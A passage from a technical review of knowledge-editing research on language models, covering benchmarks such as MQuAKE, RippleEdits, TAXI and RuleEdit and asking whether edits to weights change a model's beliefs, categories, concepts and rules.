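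The scoring was generous because a model only had to answer one of three wordings of each question correctly. The questions are harder than the one-step questions on which Yao and colleagues measured 51% for ROME, because each chains together up to four facts, and up to four of those facts are edited. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the methods hard-code new facts instead of integrating them. Their alternative, MeLLo, stores the edits in a list and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It has the model split each question into smaller ones and checks each answer against the list. With GPT-J, it answered 38.9% of the questions correctly.

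A flaw in the benchmark affects some later results. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that edits belonging to other questions invalidated the expected answers to 998 of the 3,000 questions. This happens only when a tester applies the edits for many questions together, so it doesn't affect the figures above. Zhong and colleagues corrected the set in September 2024, but a year later *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) still avoided it because of the conflicts.

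In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of consequences with RippleEdits, a benchmark of six tests. One of its edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | What the edited model should answer |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is a sibling of Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
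| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. Even so, average accuracy for methods that change the weights was between 38% and 66%. High accuracy on aliases, at least 86.8% in every setting, raised those averages. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, accuracy was 26.5% for logical generalization and about 38% for each kind of compositionality.

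Edits to facts about well-known subjects spread worst to related conclusions. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% on logical generalization for randomly chosen facts, but 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because more facts depend on a popular subject, so an edit has more to change. Broad beliefs may be hard to edit for the same reason, since they have many consequences.

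In samples of 200 ROME failures from each of three models, the model still gave the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of cases. In the rest, it declined to answer or produced something wrong or irrelevant. Putting the words "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question worked better than any change to the weights. On the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, this prompt beat ROME by an average of 29 points.

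### Consequences that are only likely

Writing such tests by hand is slow, so *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) generates them automatically. A program searches a database of triples for recurring patterns, and a language model turns the patterns into questions. The researchers edited three sizes of GPT-2 and compared how well the models answered questions about the edited facts and about their supposed consequences. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

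The largest gap, 24 points, came from constrained finetuning, which limits how far the weights may change. With this method, GPT-2 large scored 24.58 on edited facts and 0.45 on consequences. With ROME, the same model scored 10.23 and 6.08 on the same dataset, a gap of about four points.

These numbers are weak evidence about how edits spread. No method scored above 25 even on the edited facts, so most edits apparently failed, and a model can't draw conclusions from a fact it hasn't learned. Edits made through knowledge neurons, the units that Dai and colleagues linked to single facts, scored 1.34 on the edited facts but 14.26 on their consequences, which makes sense only if many of the questions about consequences don't depend on the edit. One sample question asks for Carl Sagan's occupation ("author"), although the original question was about where he worked.

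Some of the benchmark's entailments are also only likely consequences. In its main example, an edit changes the citizenship of the actress Valerie Hobson from British to Australian, and her husband's nationality is supposed to change too, because spouses typically share one. But spouses can have different nationalities, so a model that still calls the husband British has made no logical error. By contrast, if Carminowe is Prince's sibling, Prince must be Carminowe's sibling. A fair test of likely consequences would have to specify how far the model's confidence should move, which is a matter of rational belief revision rather than deduction.

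### Where the model looks up the second fact

One explanation for the failures is the order in which a model retrieves facts. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied how unedited models complete prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon, and from Lennon to Yoko Ono, without writing down Lennon's name. To find out when each name appears inside the model, they copied hidden states into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what they represent.

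In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity (Lennon in this example) first became readable at the last token of "the performer of Imagine", at about layer 9 on average. The final answer became readable at the end of the prompt, at about layer 13 or 14. When the model could recall both facts separately but failed to combine them, the bridge entity appeared later, at about layer 12.

Biran and colleagues infer that a model may identify Lennon so late that the remaining layers don't contain the fact about his spouse. To test this, they took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. Depending on the model and the token, this produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the failed cases. The researchers tried many pairs of layers and counted a case as rescued if any pair worked, so these percentages show what is possible rather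 than what a practical method would achieve.

Their account suggests how an edit could fail to affect an answer, though they did not edit any models. Suppose an edit gives John Lennon a different spouse, and the question is again about the performer of "Imagine". ROME and MEMIT write to early or middle layers, and the edit takes effect when one of those layers receives the key for "John Lennon". The prompt doesn't contain that name, so the model may identify Lennon only after the edited layers, and later layers may still supply the old spouse.

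An edit to the performer of "Imagine" would have a different problem. The prompt names the song, so the model does retrieve the new value. But the search for this value only made the new performer's name a more probable output, so later layers may not be able to use the value to look up that performer's spouse.

If the order of retrieval were the main obstacle, edits to the second fact in a chain should fail more often than edits to the first. RippleEdits allows a rough check, because its compositionality I questions depend on an edit to the first fact and its compositionality II questions depend on an edit to the second. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 37.9% on the first set and 37.7% on the second, and MEMIT scored 35.3% and 39.1%, so the expected gap does not appear. The two sets contain different questions and the model is small, so the explanation is still plausible, but it has not been proven.

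It has still guided the design of new editors. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) introduced IFMET, an editor for multi-hop questions that writes the new fact into deeper layers as well as the usual ones.

### Writing the conclusions in

Other repairs derive the conclusions in advance and insert them as further edits. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) collects rules from Wikidata, such as "a person's mother is the spouse of that person's father", and keeps those that the language model rates as true or usually true. If an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, ChainEdit queries the model for Carol's spouse. If the model outputs "Mary", ChainEdit adds (Alice, mother, Mary) to the batch of edits.

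With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, this raised logical generalization on RippleEdits from 18.6% to 58.7%. Edit success fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because MEMIT works poorly with several edits to the same subject. A modified version of MEMIT reached 98.2% edit success and 61.5% logical generalization.

Dong and colleagues also checked whether models fail these tests simply because they lack the other facts involved. They removed every question that required a fact the model lacked. Without ChainEdit, logical generalization was still only 19.5%, and when they instead supplied the missing fact in the prompt, it reached 33.1%. So the edited models mostly had the other facts but did not combine them with the edited one.

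ChainEdit uses rules to work out the consequences of an edit beforehand, then inserts them along with it. An edited model that names Mary as Alice's mother may be repeating one of these inserted facts, so the higher score is not evidence that the model infers anything from the change of father. The rules also cannot always determine what to insert. If an edit makes two people siblings, they should have the same father, but either person's father could be the one to change. Both revisions are consistent, and ChainEdit leaves the choice to the user or to another system.

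There is some evidence that inserting some conclusions helps a model reach others. In *K-Edit*, Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) edit a model to make Rishi Sunak prime minister, then also edit it to complete "The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is" with "Akshata Murty". They attach this second edit to the word "Minister", where the account of Biran and colleagues would place the bridge entity. On MQuAKE, GPT-J's multi-hop accuracy rose from 8.1% with MEMIT alone to 14.5%. When they left out the links that the questions test, accuracy still reached 11.5%. About half of the gain therefore came from something other than memorized answers, although 3.4 points is a small improvement for a model that answered 43.4% of the questions before any edit.

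### Why the edit alone does not settle the answer

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that researchers have mostly tested for the wrong kind of success. The usual tests check for what the paper calls direct generalization, in which changing the model's answer to one prompt also changes its immediate continuation of a more complex prompt. The paper gives a mathematical reason why an edit cannot guarantee this.

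An edit request specifies the right continuation for only a few texts. Two edited models could both complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome", but one could answer "Italy" and the other "France" when a user asks for the country. The editing objective scores only the completion of the text in the request, so both models would get a perfect score.

In symbols, let $p$ be the distribution of texts that the edit asks for, $P_{\theta'}$ the edited model and $z$ a multi-hop question. The request does not contain $z$, so $p(z) = 0$. The edit fits perfectly when

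$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\Vert\, P_{\theta'}\big) = 0,$$

where KL measures how far the model's probabilities are from the target. Texts with zero probability under $p$ contribute nothing to this quantity, so the condition can hold whatever the model answers after $z$. Ye and colleagues call this non-identifiability. What selects one model from all those that fit is inductive bias, meaning everything apart from the edit data that favors some solutions over others. It includes the original weights, the choice of layer and the settings of the search.

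The argument is valid, but it does not by itself explain why edits fail on multi-hop questions. Most paraphrases are also missing from the edit request, yet models edited with ROME usually give the new answer to them. All learning from limited examples depends on inductive bias. The argument shows that fitting the edit cannot guarantee the right conclusion, but it does not show how often a given method will reach it. ChainEdit and K-Edit avoid the problem by adding some of the conclusions to the request, but a person or a system then has to list them.

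### Subject overfitting

Subject overfitting is a case of non-identifiability. MEMIT ties the change to the subject's key, so a model that outputs "Rome" whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up can fit the edit request as well as one that has learned the intended fact.

Ye and colleagues measured it with EVOKE, a benchmark of false edits designed to expose overfitting. One edit changes the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. The benchmark tests whether the model rates "Philadelphia" as more probable than "musician" after "The profession of Spike Hughes is", and whether it also gives Philadelphia as the origin of other people from London. The table shows how often the new object was more probable than the right answer, before and after MEMIT edits.

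| Model | Same subject, different relation | Different subject, same relation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% → 72.9% | 10.4% → 18.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.4% → 70.3% | 16.2% → 21.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.3% → 75.3% | 13.8% → 18.6% |

The edits affected other questions about the same subject far more than questions about other subjects, as we would expect from the update formula. However, the test compares only two candidate answers, so the models would not necessarily write "Philadelphia" in 70% to 75% of cases.

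Overfitting can also make an edit look better than it is. *COMPKE* (Cheng, Kan et al., 2025) uses questions with several right answers, such as where two films were both shot, and edits facts by adding or removing objects. ROME and MEMIT scored between 15% and 29% on three open models when the edits for one question were applied at a time. On the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, MEMIT scored 22.4% and MeLLo 3.8%. Cheng and colleagues examined individual answers and found that MEMIT's advantage came largely from the model repeating the new objects in response to any related question.

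Some of the overfitting may come from a setting that researchers copied from one method to the next. ROME and MEMIT search for the new value with a high learning rate of 0.5, which takes large steps, and then shrink the result if it is too large. Many later methods, including AlphaEdit, kept these settings because they make edits fast and the search still succeeds. Ye and colleagues found that the resulting values lie well outside the range of the model's normal hidden states, even after shrinking.

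Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 and allowing 100 steps instead of 25 brought the values back into the normal range. On Llama 3.1 8B, this version of MEMIT did better on every measure than MEMIT-LTI, which adds three constraints to prevent overfitting. The fast and slow searches both satisfy the edit request, which illustrates non-identifiability. The result also suggests that some published failures reflect a poor setting rather than a limit of locate-then-edit methods, though the comparison covers only one model.

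### Edited models in ordinary conversation

Ye and colleagues propose compositional generalization as an alternative to direct generalization. They treat each relation as a function. If $\varphi_1$ gives the city where something stands and $\varphi_2$ gives the country of a city, the answer to a two-step question $q$ about a subject $s$ is

$$f(s, r_1, r_2) = C(\varphi_1, \varphi_2;\, q),$$

where $C$ is the model's general ability to break up a question and combine the partial answers. An edit then has to change only one value, $\varphi_1(\text{Eiffel Tower}) = \text{Rome}$. The model already has $\varphi_2$ and $C$ from its earlier training. Ye and colleagues argue that developers now strengthen $C$ mainly by training models in conversations, so tests that ask a model to continue a bare sentence fail to bring it into use.

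To test this, the researchers edited one EVOKE fact at a time into four chat models and asked the multi-hop questions as a user would, with no instruction to reason. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 5 for whether it used the new fact to reach its conclusion. The researchers then converted the average scores to a scale of 0 to 100. On a sample of 100 responses, the model's scores correlated closely with human ratings (0.88).

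| Model | Unedited | Finetuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 8.4 | 33.0 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

Most individual responses were either very good or very bad. With ROME on Qwen3.5 9B, 56.7% got the top score and 24.2% got zero. Of the correct answers, 81.3% included step-by-step reasoning, compared with 75% before the edit. So even the unedited model tends to work through such questions in writing. This supports the complaint that testing immediate answers requires models to do something they don't normally do.

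The responses can be fluent and partly invented. After an edit changed the location of Wanne-Eickel Central Station from Germany to Switzerland, the model correctly listed Switzerland's four official languages, but also placed the station in the canton of Aargau. When an edit made Tamil the original language of *Mariana Pineda*, a Spanish play, the model called it a Tamil epic poem and named places where Tamil is an official language. In one response that scored zero, the model stated the new fact, then retracted it and answered from the old one.

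Sometimes a correct final answer doesn't show whether the edit worked. One edit changes an official language from English to German, and the question is which language family that language belongs to. The answer is "Germanic" either way, so a scorer has to check the intermediate steps. *PokeMQA* (2023) had already proposed counting a multi-hop answer as correct only if every intermediate answer is also correct.

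These results show that older tests understated what edited models can do, but the reason is less clear. Ye and colleagues attribute the success to the reasoning ability of modern models, and the scores do rise from the weakest model to the strongest. But Qwen1.5, with only half a billion weights, reached 49.6 with ROME, 16 points below the strongest model. This suggests that much of the difference from earlier results comes from the type of question and the scoring. The researchers also scored bare prompts by how often the new object was more probable than the right answer, but used the 0-to-5 score for conversations. Applying the same score to both would show how much the conversation contributes.

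### A changed belief or a changed premise

The success of written reasoning fits Biran and colleagues' account. When a model writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", Lennon's name becomes part of the text, and the model processes it from the lowest layer up, including any edited layers. Written steps therefore give the model the second pass that the researchers produced artificially by moving hidden states back to earlier layers.

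It is less clear that such a model believes the edited fact under the working definition, which requires it to consistently assert the fact, reason from it and act on it. A model that places Wanne-Eickel in Switzerland and then lists the Swiss languages has asserted the claim and drawn an inference. The inference counts even though the model wrote it out, since people also work out many consequences of their beliefs one step at a time.

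But a model can reason just as well from a premise it has only been given. The "Imagine that" prompt of Cohen and colleagues led to more correct conclusions than ROME, though nobody would say it changed what the model believes. Correct answers to multi-hop questions therefore don't show whether the model believes the premise or is only using one it was given. The conversations that Ye and colleagues recorded are somewhat better evidence of belief, because the model supplied the new fact itself, without a reminder in the prompt.

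The edits lack stability. On Qwen3.5 9B, MEMIT's edits scored 60.8 in conversation, but in 75.3% of tests on other relations, MEMIT made the new object more probable than the right answer. Someone who believed that Spike Hughes came from Philadelphia would be unlikely to give "Philadelphia" as Hughes's profession. Almost a quarter of the responses after ROME edits scored zero, the score for answers that use the old fact, reject the new one or are empty.

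So far, the evidence that an edit changes a premise is stronger than the evidence that it changes a belief. The edit gives the model a statement to use when the subject is named, and a capable model can reason from it. A harder test would use tasks that depend on the fact but don't mention the subject. For example, a tester could ask for a rail route across the Ruhr, the German region where Wanne-Eickel station really is. A model that believed the station was in Switzerland should not include it in the route.

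### Which broader beliefs could be reached this way

Ye and colleagues edited only facts, so applying their account to other beliefs is a prediction. The account should work best when the new belief fits in a short statement about a named subject, the question brings up that subject, and the model already knows the other premises and how to combine them.

Some category changes meet these conditions. After the edit "a cobra is a dog", a model that reasons in writing could recall the new category and conclude that cobras bark. This might also work for rules. If a model recalls the altered formula for the geometric mean, √(a + b), it can apply it to 16 and 9 and get 5, without a separate edit for every pair of numbers. A model could also use a public figure's stance to predict how that person would vote.

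A view about taxing the wealthy is harder for a model to recall when it is relevant, because many of the questions it affects don't mention the subject. For example, asking whether a city should cut its library budget does little to prompt the model to recall the edited sentence, and the model cannot reason from a premise it hasn't recalled.

Moral beliefs raise a further problem even when the model recalls the relevant premise. A model may recall that people should keep their promises, but its advice also depends on how it weighs a promise against the harm of keeping it. In Ye and colleagues' terms, that weighing is part of $C$, the procedure for combining premises, which they assume an edit leaves intact. An editor would have to change $C$ itself to change the weighing, and a triple can't specify that change.

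## Relations, categories and concepts

If editing a general belief also changed every specific belief it covers, one edit could replace hundreds. Researchers have looked for this effect in edits to relations, categories, concepts and common sense.

### Editing the relation

RaKE, a benchmark by Wei and colleagues, restates CounterFact-style edits as edits to the relation. Changing Lyon's twin city from Beirut to Manila then means lowering the probability of "twin city" after "The relation between Lyon and Beirut is" and raising it after "The relation between Lyon and Manila is". Ideally, either this edit or the usual edit to the object would alone change the answers to questions about both the relation and the object.

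The table shows how often GPT-J rated the new answer above the old one after ROME edits.

| Form of the edit | Object questions | Object questions, reworded | Relation questions | Relation questions, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object edited | 100.0% | 99.5% | 91.4% | 74.5% |
| Relation edited | 31.0% | 31.9% | 100.0% | 96.0% |

After an edit to the relation, the model kept the old answer to most object questions. Even the 31% transfer rate probably overstates the effect, because unedited models sometimes prefer the false object too.

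The 91.4% for transfer in the other direction, from object edits to relation questions, is misleadingly high. Wei and colleagues also measured the average gap in probability between the new and old answers. After an object edit, the gap was 99.5 percentage points on object questions but only 0.13 points on relation questions. On GPT-2 XL, edits through knowledge neurons succeeded on only 30.5% of object questions, yet the edited models still passed 83.4% of the relation questions, so a model apparently needs little or no successful editing to pass them.

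Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied where models store relations in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*. They ran causal tracing on 1,207 statements, corrupting the words for the relation instead of the subject. The strongest effects moved to higher MLP layers and to attention in the middle and upper layers. They conclude that models store entities and relations separately, and that it is unreasonable to control knowledge by changing the weights identified by this kind of tracing.

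The RaKE paper attributes the poor results to editors that leave attention unchanged. Its own figures count against this, because ROME and MEMIT change only MLP weights and both reached 100% on the relation prompts on GPT-J. The edits failed to transfer to object questions, which looks more like the reversal problem than an edit in the wrong place.

RaKE also covers only one pair of names at a time. A broader edit would change what "twin city" means for every pair of cities, which the benchmark does not test.

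Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Relation Also Knows* that editors guided mainly by the subject neglect the relation and therefore overgeneralize. Their relation-focused editor substantially reduced this problem and stayed competitive on other measures. This helps with subject overfitting, but changing a belief about a whole category requires an edit with broader effects.

### Moving a subject to another category

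It is often unclear what should follow from a false fact, so Powell and colleagues wrote the TAXI benchmark by hand. Each of its 976 edits moves a subject to another category within the same broad group, such as animals, foods or vehicles. For example, a pitbull can become a cat but not a truck. The edit states the subject's new category without mentioning any properties.

All the questions are multiple choice, and random guessing would get about 25% right. If $p^{c}$ is the set of properties of the old category and $p^{c^*}$ that of the new one, the measures are:

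- **Edit success:** how often the model chooses the new category after "A pitbull is a type of".
- **Property success:** how often it chooses correctly for all the properties in $p^{c^*}$.
- **Consistency:** how often it chooses correctly for $p^{c^*} \setminus p^{c}$, the properties that only the new category has. A dog that becomes a cat should stop barking.
- **Invariance:** how often it chooses correctly for $p^{c^*} \cap p^{c}$, the properties that both categories share, such as having four legs.

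Powell and colleagues edited Llama 2 (7 billion weights) and gave similar questions to 19 people, who answered 100 each.

| | Edit success | Property success | Consistency | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3% | 24% | 14% | 78% |
| Finetuning | 98% | 31% | 23% | 73% |
| ROME | 78% | 48% | 43% | 76% |
| "Imagine" prompt | 100% | 55% | 47% | 91% |
| People | – | 87% | 86% | 91% |

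Consistency is the most informative column, because a model can answer questions about shared properties without any edit. Finetuning taught the model the new category almost every time, but its consistency was no better than chance. ROME changed fewer categories but did almost twice as well as finetuning on the properties that should follow from the new category. ROME did slightly better on rare subjects such as the Pekingese (45%) than on common ones such as the Labrador (40%). This fits Cohen and colleagues' finding that edits to popular subjects spread worst, though the difference here is much smaller.

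The prompt "Imagine that a pitbull was a kind of cat" scored only four points higher than ROME on consistency. The prompt gives the model the premise directly, so most of the gap between ROME and the human score is probably due to how poorly this model draws such inferences, and only a small part to how ROME stores the edit.

The people in the study were also told to imagine the new category, so they were reasoning from a supposition and didn't change what they believed about pitbulls. Their 86% score shows that the questions have clear answers, but not how thoroughly people revise their beliefs when they learn that something belongs to a different category.

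### Redefining a concept

Wang and colleagues replace a concept's definition $d$ with the definition $d^*$ of another concept. For example, an edit could make "publisher" mean "very tall building". Victoria University Press should then no longer count as a publisher. To test this, they ask the model whether an instance $t$ belongs to the concept $C$, before and after the edit, and average the difference:

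$$\text{Instance Change} = I_{\theta}(t \in C) - I_{\theta_e}(t \in C^*)$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the model classifies $t$ as a member and 0 otherwise. The original model is $\theta$ and the edited model is $\theta_e$. The score would be 100% if every instance went from member to non-member.

The table compares this score with edit success, measured as the share of words in the new definition that the model predicts correctly. In these tests, the new definition came from a related concept.

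| | Llama 2 7B Chat: definition | Llama 2 7B Chat: instances | Mistral 7B: definition | Mistral 7B: instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| ROME | 92.5% | 32.7% | 96.5% | 10.6% |
| MEMIT | 91.2% | 30.8% | 95.2% | 16.8% |
| New definition in the prompt | 89.2% | 3.8% | 90.2% | 0.4% |

Predicting each word correctly doesn't guarantee that a model will write the whole definition, because small deviations add up as it generates text. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 judge whether the definitions Llama 2 wrote were closer to the new version or the old. Finetuning did best, with 366 closer to the new definition and 71 closer to the old, but it had almost no effect on which things the model counted as instances.

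Overlap between the old and new definitions explains little of the shortfall. Some instances might still fit a new definition taken from a related concept, but the scores were nearly the same when it came from an unrelated one. In that case, instance change with ROME on Llama 2, for example, was 34.5%.

The measure could also overstate the successes because it counts any change from member to non-member. A model that can no longer identify publishers at all would also score well. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) give some reason to worry about this in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*. They made concept edits one after another with ROME on Llama 2 7B, with and without PRUNE, which limits how much the accumulated change to the weights can grow in any one direction.

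| Number of edits | ROME: edit success | ROME: instance change | ROME with PRUNE: edit success | ROME with PRUNE: instance change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.2% | 25% | 75.7% | 25% |
| 50 | 55.4% | 12% | 56.5% | 8% |
| 100 | 28.3% | 10% | 46.2% | 20% |
| 200 | 10.1% | −9% | 35.8% | 32% |

With PRUNE, instance change rose between 50 and 200 edits while edit success fell. If instance change measured only the consequences of new definitions, it should not rise when edit success falls. A negative score means the model counted more instances as members after the edits than before.

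Ma and colleagues nevertheless agree with Wang and colleagues' main point that ROME mostly changes a concept's definition and leaves the link between the concept and its instances intact. They also found that both the edits and the model's general abilities deteriorated faster with concept edits than with factual edits. After 100 concept edits, the model's accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another had fallen to zero. They attribute the difference to concepts being abstract, but definitions are also longer than the names that factual edits insert, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

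Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by tracing the concept "publisher" through the layers of Llama 2. Attention in the early layers mattered more for definitions and for questions linking an instance to the concept than for questions about the instance alone. As with relations, such traces are weak evidence about where an edit would work.

Another possible explanation is that the model answers from its stored association between Victoria University Press and the word "publisher". The question "Is Victoria University Press a publisher?" names the edited concept, so the model may well retrieve the new definition, "very tall building". But nothing in the edit makes it compare that definition with what it knows about the press, and the stored association is an easier way to answer. This would also explain why stating the new definition in the prompt had so little effect.

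### Adding one feature to a concept

Changes spread further when Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, edited hidden states instead of weights. Their method, REMEDI, takes a noun such as "olive" and a feature such as "is made of metal", and replaces the noun's hidden state at one layer with

$$z = h_{\text{noun}} + W h_{\text{feature}} + b,$$

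where $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the method learns from examples. GPT-J then processes the rest of the text as usual.

The researchers used a dataset in which people had listed the typical features of 541 everyday concepts. After REMEDI added a feature, the features that tend to accompany it became more probable by an average of 7.1 percentage points. For example, adding "made of metal" to an olive made "shiny" more probable. When the researchers put the new feature in the prompt instead, the increase was only 0.4 points. Unrelated features hardly changed with either method. Some of the noun's original features became more probable and others less, probably because some conflicted with the new one, as "edible" does for an olive made of metal.

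A changed concept should produce this pattern, but REMEDI was trained to produce it. Each of its 5,000 training examples paired an added feature with a second feature that often accompanies it, and training raised the probability of the second. The tests used new examples, so the method had learned something general about which features go together. This is still weaker evidence of a changed concept than if GPT-J had inferred the connection from the added feature alone. The change also lasts only while the model processes that prompt, so a lasting change of belief would require applying it every time the word came up.

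### Common sense

"Soil absorbs oil" is also a general belief, but it has no single right object, since soil absorbs many things. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) therefore had models judge whole statements as true or false. GPT-2 XL began at about 51% accuracy, which is close to guessing, and causal tracing showed no clear pattern. Finetuning it for the task raised accuracy to between 74% and 77%, and clear effects then appeared at the subject, verb and object, mostly in early MLP layers.

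They then adapted MEMIT so that an edit could attach to any of the three words, and used it to correct the remaining mistakes. The table gives F1 scores on two datasets. Here, F1 measures how well the model separates true from false statements.

| GPT-2 XL | PEP3k | 20Q |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| Further finetuning | 80.9 | 77.4 |
| Edit at the subject | 84.7 | 86.5 |
| Edit at the verb | 91.9 | 79.0 |
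| Edit at the object | 86.7 | 88.1 |

The best edits beat finetuning by almost 11 points on each dataset. Another version of finetuning corrected more mistakes, but it also made more than half of the correct answers wrong. The best word to edit differed between the datasets, and Gupta and colleagues found no rule for choosing it.

These scores include the statements that the edits directly corrected, so they are weak evidence of whether the underlying belief changed. Gupta and colleagues tested this separately by replacing one word at a time with a synonym. The table shows how often the model then gave the right answer on PEP3k.

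| Word edited | Synonym for the subject | Synonym for the verb | Synonym for the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 23.5% | 23.3% |
| Subject | 27.8% | 56.8% | 58.7% |
| Verb | 57.4% | 34.5% | 71.1% |
| Object | 57.5% | 54.4% | 27.9% |

Each edit worked worst when a synonym replaced the word the edit was attached to. After an edit at "soil", the model was more likely to accept "Soil absorbs grease" than "Dirt absorbs oil". ROME's formula predicts this pattern, because "dirt" has a different key from "soil". An editor who can attach the edit to the verb or the object has more options, but the edit still depends on a particular word.

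Gupta and colleagues also checked statements that support the corrected judgment, such as "Soil is porous, so it can absorb oil". Accuracy on these was 31.1% before editing and between 31.1% and 35.9% afterward. This failure is less serious than it may seem, because the statements give reasons for the judgment rather than follow from it, and a person can learn that soil absorbs oil without learning why.

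A later method, *CONCEPTEDIT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), extends edits to related cases by writing those cases out. It is a different project from Wang and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. A model first completes common-sense statements, and a second model, VERA, scores the results for plausibility. For statements that need correcting, GPT-4o replaces particular things with general concepts, then replaces those concepts with new examples. A statement about a person who goes jogging might become one about exercise, and then one about swimming. This produced about 160,000 statements for the edits.

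Zhang and colleagues applied the method to four models, including Llama 3 8B. The edited models wrote more plausible statements than the originals, and the best of them also improved on five common-sense tests. Leaving out the step that goes through general concepts lowered the plausibility scores.

VERA selected the errors and scored the results, so part of the gain may reflect its biases. Two human experts saw similar improvements, but they judged only statements that VERA had already accepted. The test questions are better evidence because they did not involve VERA. However, like ChainEdit, the method inserts particular cases along with the general statement, so its success does not show that a model would derive those cases from the general statement alone.

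### From the general statement to its instances

Edits to categories, concepts and common sense all change the general statement more reliably than they change how the model handles the cases it covers. For example, an edited model may give a new definition of "publisher" but still classify the same companies as publishers. Such a model asserts a claim without drawing inferences from it, so it doesn't meet the working definition of belief.

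Language models can infer that members of a category have a property of that category, at least when the prompt states the property. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked four unedited chat models questions such as whether corgis are "daxable", given that dogs are. Because the word is invented, the models could not answer from stored knowledge about corgis. They answered 79% to 90% of the questions correctly, depending on the model and the set of word pairs.

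But the models also relied on similarity. They were more likely to extend a property to a member that closely resembled the rest of the category, and they sometimes extended it to similar things outside the category. People also extend a new property of birds more readily to robins than to penguins. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that work such as TAXI assumes that a change of category must show up directly in a model's answers. If models rely partly on similarity, an edit that only relabels a cobra as a dog should have a limited effect, because the model's other associations with cobras still make them resemble snakes. An editor might then have to change some of those associations too.

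Almost all of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier. Nobody appears to have repeated RaKE, TAXI or the experiments of Gupta and colleagues on models from 2025 or 2026. The concept benchmark of Wang and colleagues is still in use, for example in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), which tests long series of edits. An especially useful test would be to let a recent chat model write out its reasoning after a category edit, since writing out the reasoning helped so much with facts.

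The closest recent experiment changes hidden states rather than weights. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) describes steering a model's representation of Tokyo so that it predicts France instead of Japan as the country. The model should then also place Tokyo in Western Europe and in Europe, with no further intervention. If the new country is China, the answers "Eastern Asia" and "Asia" should stay the same. Where the higher categories should have changed, the best method carried the change over to them in only 30% to 45% of cases on average, depending on the model.

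## Rules, formulas and long passages

A rule applies to more cases than an editor could list. For example, after an edit that redefines the geometric mean as √(a + b), the model should give the new result for any pair of numbers. A mathematical rule determines the exact result in each case, so checking whether an edit has carried over to individual cases is easier than with most concepts. Long passages are difficult because their content doesn't fit into a short answer to a single prompt.

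### Two benchmarks called RuleEdit

Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2025) compiled legal, medical and historical rules in *RuleEdit* to test whether one edit to a general rule could replace many edits to particular cases. Jizhi Zhang and colleagues (2026) released a separate benchmark, also called *RuleEdit*, with 80 rules related to geometry. Each rule appears as a formula, a description in words and a numerical instance.

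In April 2026 Wang and colleagues (not the team that studied concepts) extended Zhang's benchmark to 200 rules from mathematics and physics. They used the language model Gemini to write the false rules and test items, which an annotator then checked.

### Different layers for different forms

In GPT-J, causal tracing pointed to early layers for formulas and descriptions and to middle layers for instances. Wang and colleagues found a similar separation in two Qwen models, with peaks around layers 3 to 5 and 12 to 14. In Llama 3 8B, the peaks were closer together, at layers 7 to 9 and 15 to 16. The averages cover 1,000 prompts per form, but these are 200 prompts repeated five times, so the evidence is weaker than 1,000 different prompts would provide.

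Their editor, Distributed Multi-Layer Editing (DMLE), follows this pattern. It is a version of MEMIT that makes two updates. In the early layers, it looks for weights $W$ that minimize the combined error on formulas and descriptions:

$$\sum_{(k_f, v_f)} \lVert Wk_f - v_f \rVert^2 + \sum_{(k_d, v_d)} \lVert Wk_d - v_d \rVert^2$$

Here $k_f$ and $k_d$ are the keys for the formula and description prompts, and $v_f$ and $v_d$ are the values that produce the new answers. A second update in the middle layers does the same for instances.

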